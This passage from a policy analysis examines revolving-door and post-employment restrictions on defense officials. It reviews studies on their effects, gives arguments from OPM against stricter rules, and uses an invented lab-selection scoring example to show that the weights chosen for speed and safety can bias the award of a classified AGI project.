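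Fewer studies have tested whether the laws improve decisions. Law and Long (2012) found that state revolving-door laws temporarily held down electricity prices for industry but had no effect on prices for homes and shops. Fisman and colleagues also describe a study by Brancaccio and Kang (2025), which found that municipal bonds became simpler after states restricted the later jobs of officials who help issue them. That is consistent with underwriters having less influence. This is probably the closest parallel to defense purchasing, since the officials settled the terms of deals with private firms.

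Evidence on the Pentagon's own limits is thinner. Officers who left just before section 1045 took effect on December 12, 2017, would make a natural comparison group, since the rule was fairly unexpected and few could have timed their departure to avoid it. But Covington noted that the section was unclear about whether it applied to people who had already left, so some of them may have acted as if it did.

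Levine and colleagues instead examined departures before and after the change. Two-star officers had reason to retire early, since a third star now restricted them for two years instead of one. Their departure rate showed no lasting rise compared with one-star officers. Quality may still have fallen, because when a good two-star turns down promotion, someone else takes the post and the totals stay the same. A retired three-star said he had friends who turned down promotion, while an ethics official saw no such effect. A four-year ban might also have effects that the extra year did not.

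### The case against stricter rules

Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, argues that rules force people to choose between public and private careers when the country would benefit if they did both. Fewer than 2 percent of American workers are federal employees, Kupor wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). Nearly anyone the government would want to borrow from industry has unvested stock, and he thinks making them give it up is unworkable.

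He also wants to show technologists that good work in government can lead to a good job outside. He told an audience in January 2026 that "we can deal with the ethics issues", according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

Kupor's argument is strongest for junior engineers, who have little power over purchases. But they may not be the hardest people to find, since more than 35,000 people expressed interest in about 1,000 Tech Force places, though many may never have applied. The government has also lost experts it already had, including about a quarter of the IRS's technology staff in 2025.

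Levine and colleagues have better evidence that rules deter experts. Senior Pentagon officials told them of engineers, scientists and software specialists who declined jobs partly because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards. These accounts were second-hand, and the same officials also blamed low pay. Officials subject to the rules also have an interest in loosening them. Still, nobody involved in this recruiting disagreed. An AGI project would need these short-term specialists, and a long ban would be easier to justify for generals and senior appointees than for a researcher on a two-year contract.

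### Choosing a lead lab

In this invented example, officials must choose lab A or lab B to lead a classified project, and five evaluators score each lab out of 100.

| | Speed | Safety | Speed counts 50% | Speed counts 60% | Speed counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| Lab B | 75 | 85 | 80 | 79 | 78 |

With equal weights, B wins by 5 points. As in the earlier example, one evaluator who adds 10 points to A's total raises A's average by only 2, so the panel keeps that evaluator from changing the result. If speed counts for 60 percent, B leads by only 1 point, and the same evaluator can make A win.

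In a close contest, the other restraints must also work. If she hopes for a job at A, a pay ban must cover her role and apply to other transaction agreements, which is uncertain today. She must have sold any shares in A, including private ones. If she is on leave from A, she cannot be on the panel. A retired general now at A must not call her or coach A's team on a program he once ran. Because the project is secret, the register of letters could not show his link to it, so inspectors with clearances would have to check.

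Levine and colleagues doubt that removing the rules they reviewed would noticeably affect the Pentagon's ability to keep its contracts at arm's length, partly because losing bidders can protest. That safeguard would be weak in a classified project.

The weights given to the criteria affect the result more than any evaluator does. A wins whenever speed counts for more than 62.5 percent of the score. The official who sets it at 70 percent may own no shares, want no job in industry and know nobody at A. She may have spent her career among people who think being first matters most, or she may work for a president who thinks so. A would still win if everyone followed every rule on jobs, shares and contacts. A might be the right choice if a rival country were close behind, but the official's career record could not show whether she chose the weight because of evidence or outlook.

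Officials could reduce this bias by fixing the weights in writing before they know who will bid. They could also ask a second group from outside the AI industry, such as nuclear safety engineers or weapons testers, to set weights separately. If one group chose 45 percent and the other 70, a congressional committee with clearances would see that the choice of lab depended on that disagreement, and could ask each group for its reasons. If both chose 70, the committee would learn much less, because both groups might have absorbed the same belief in speed.
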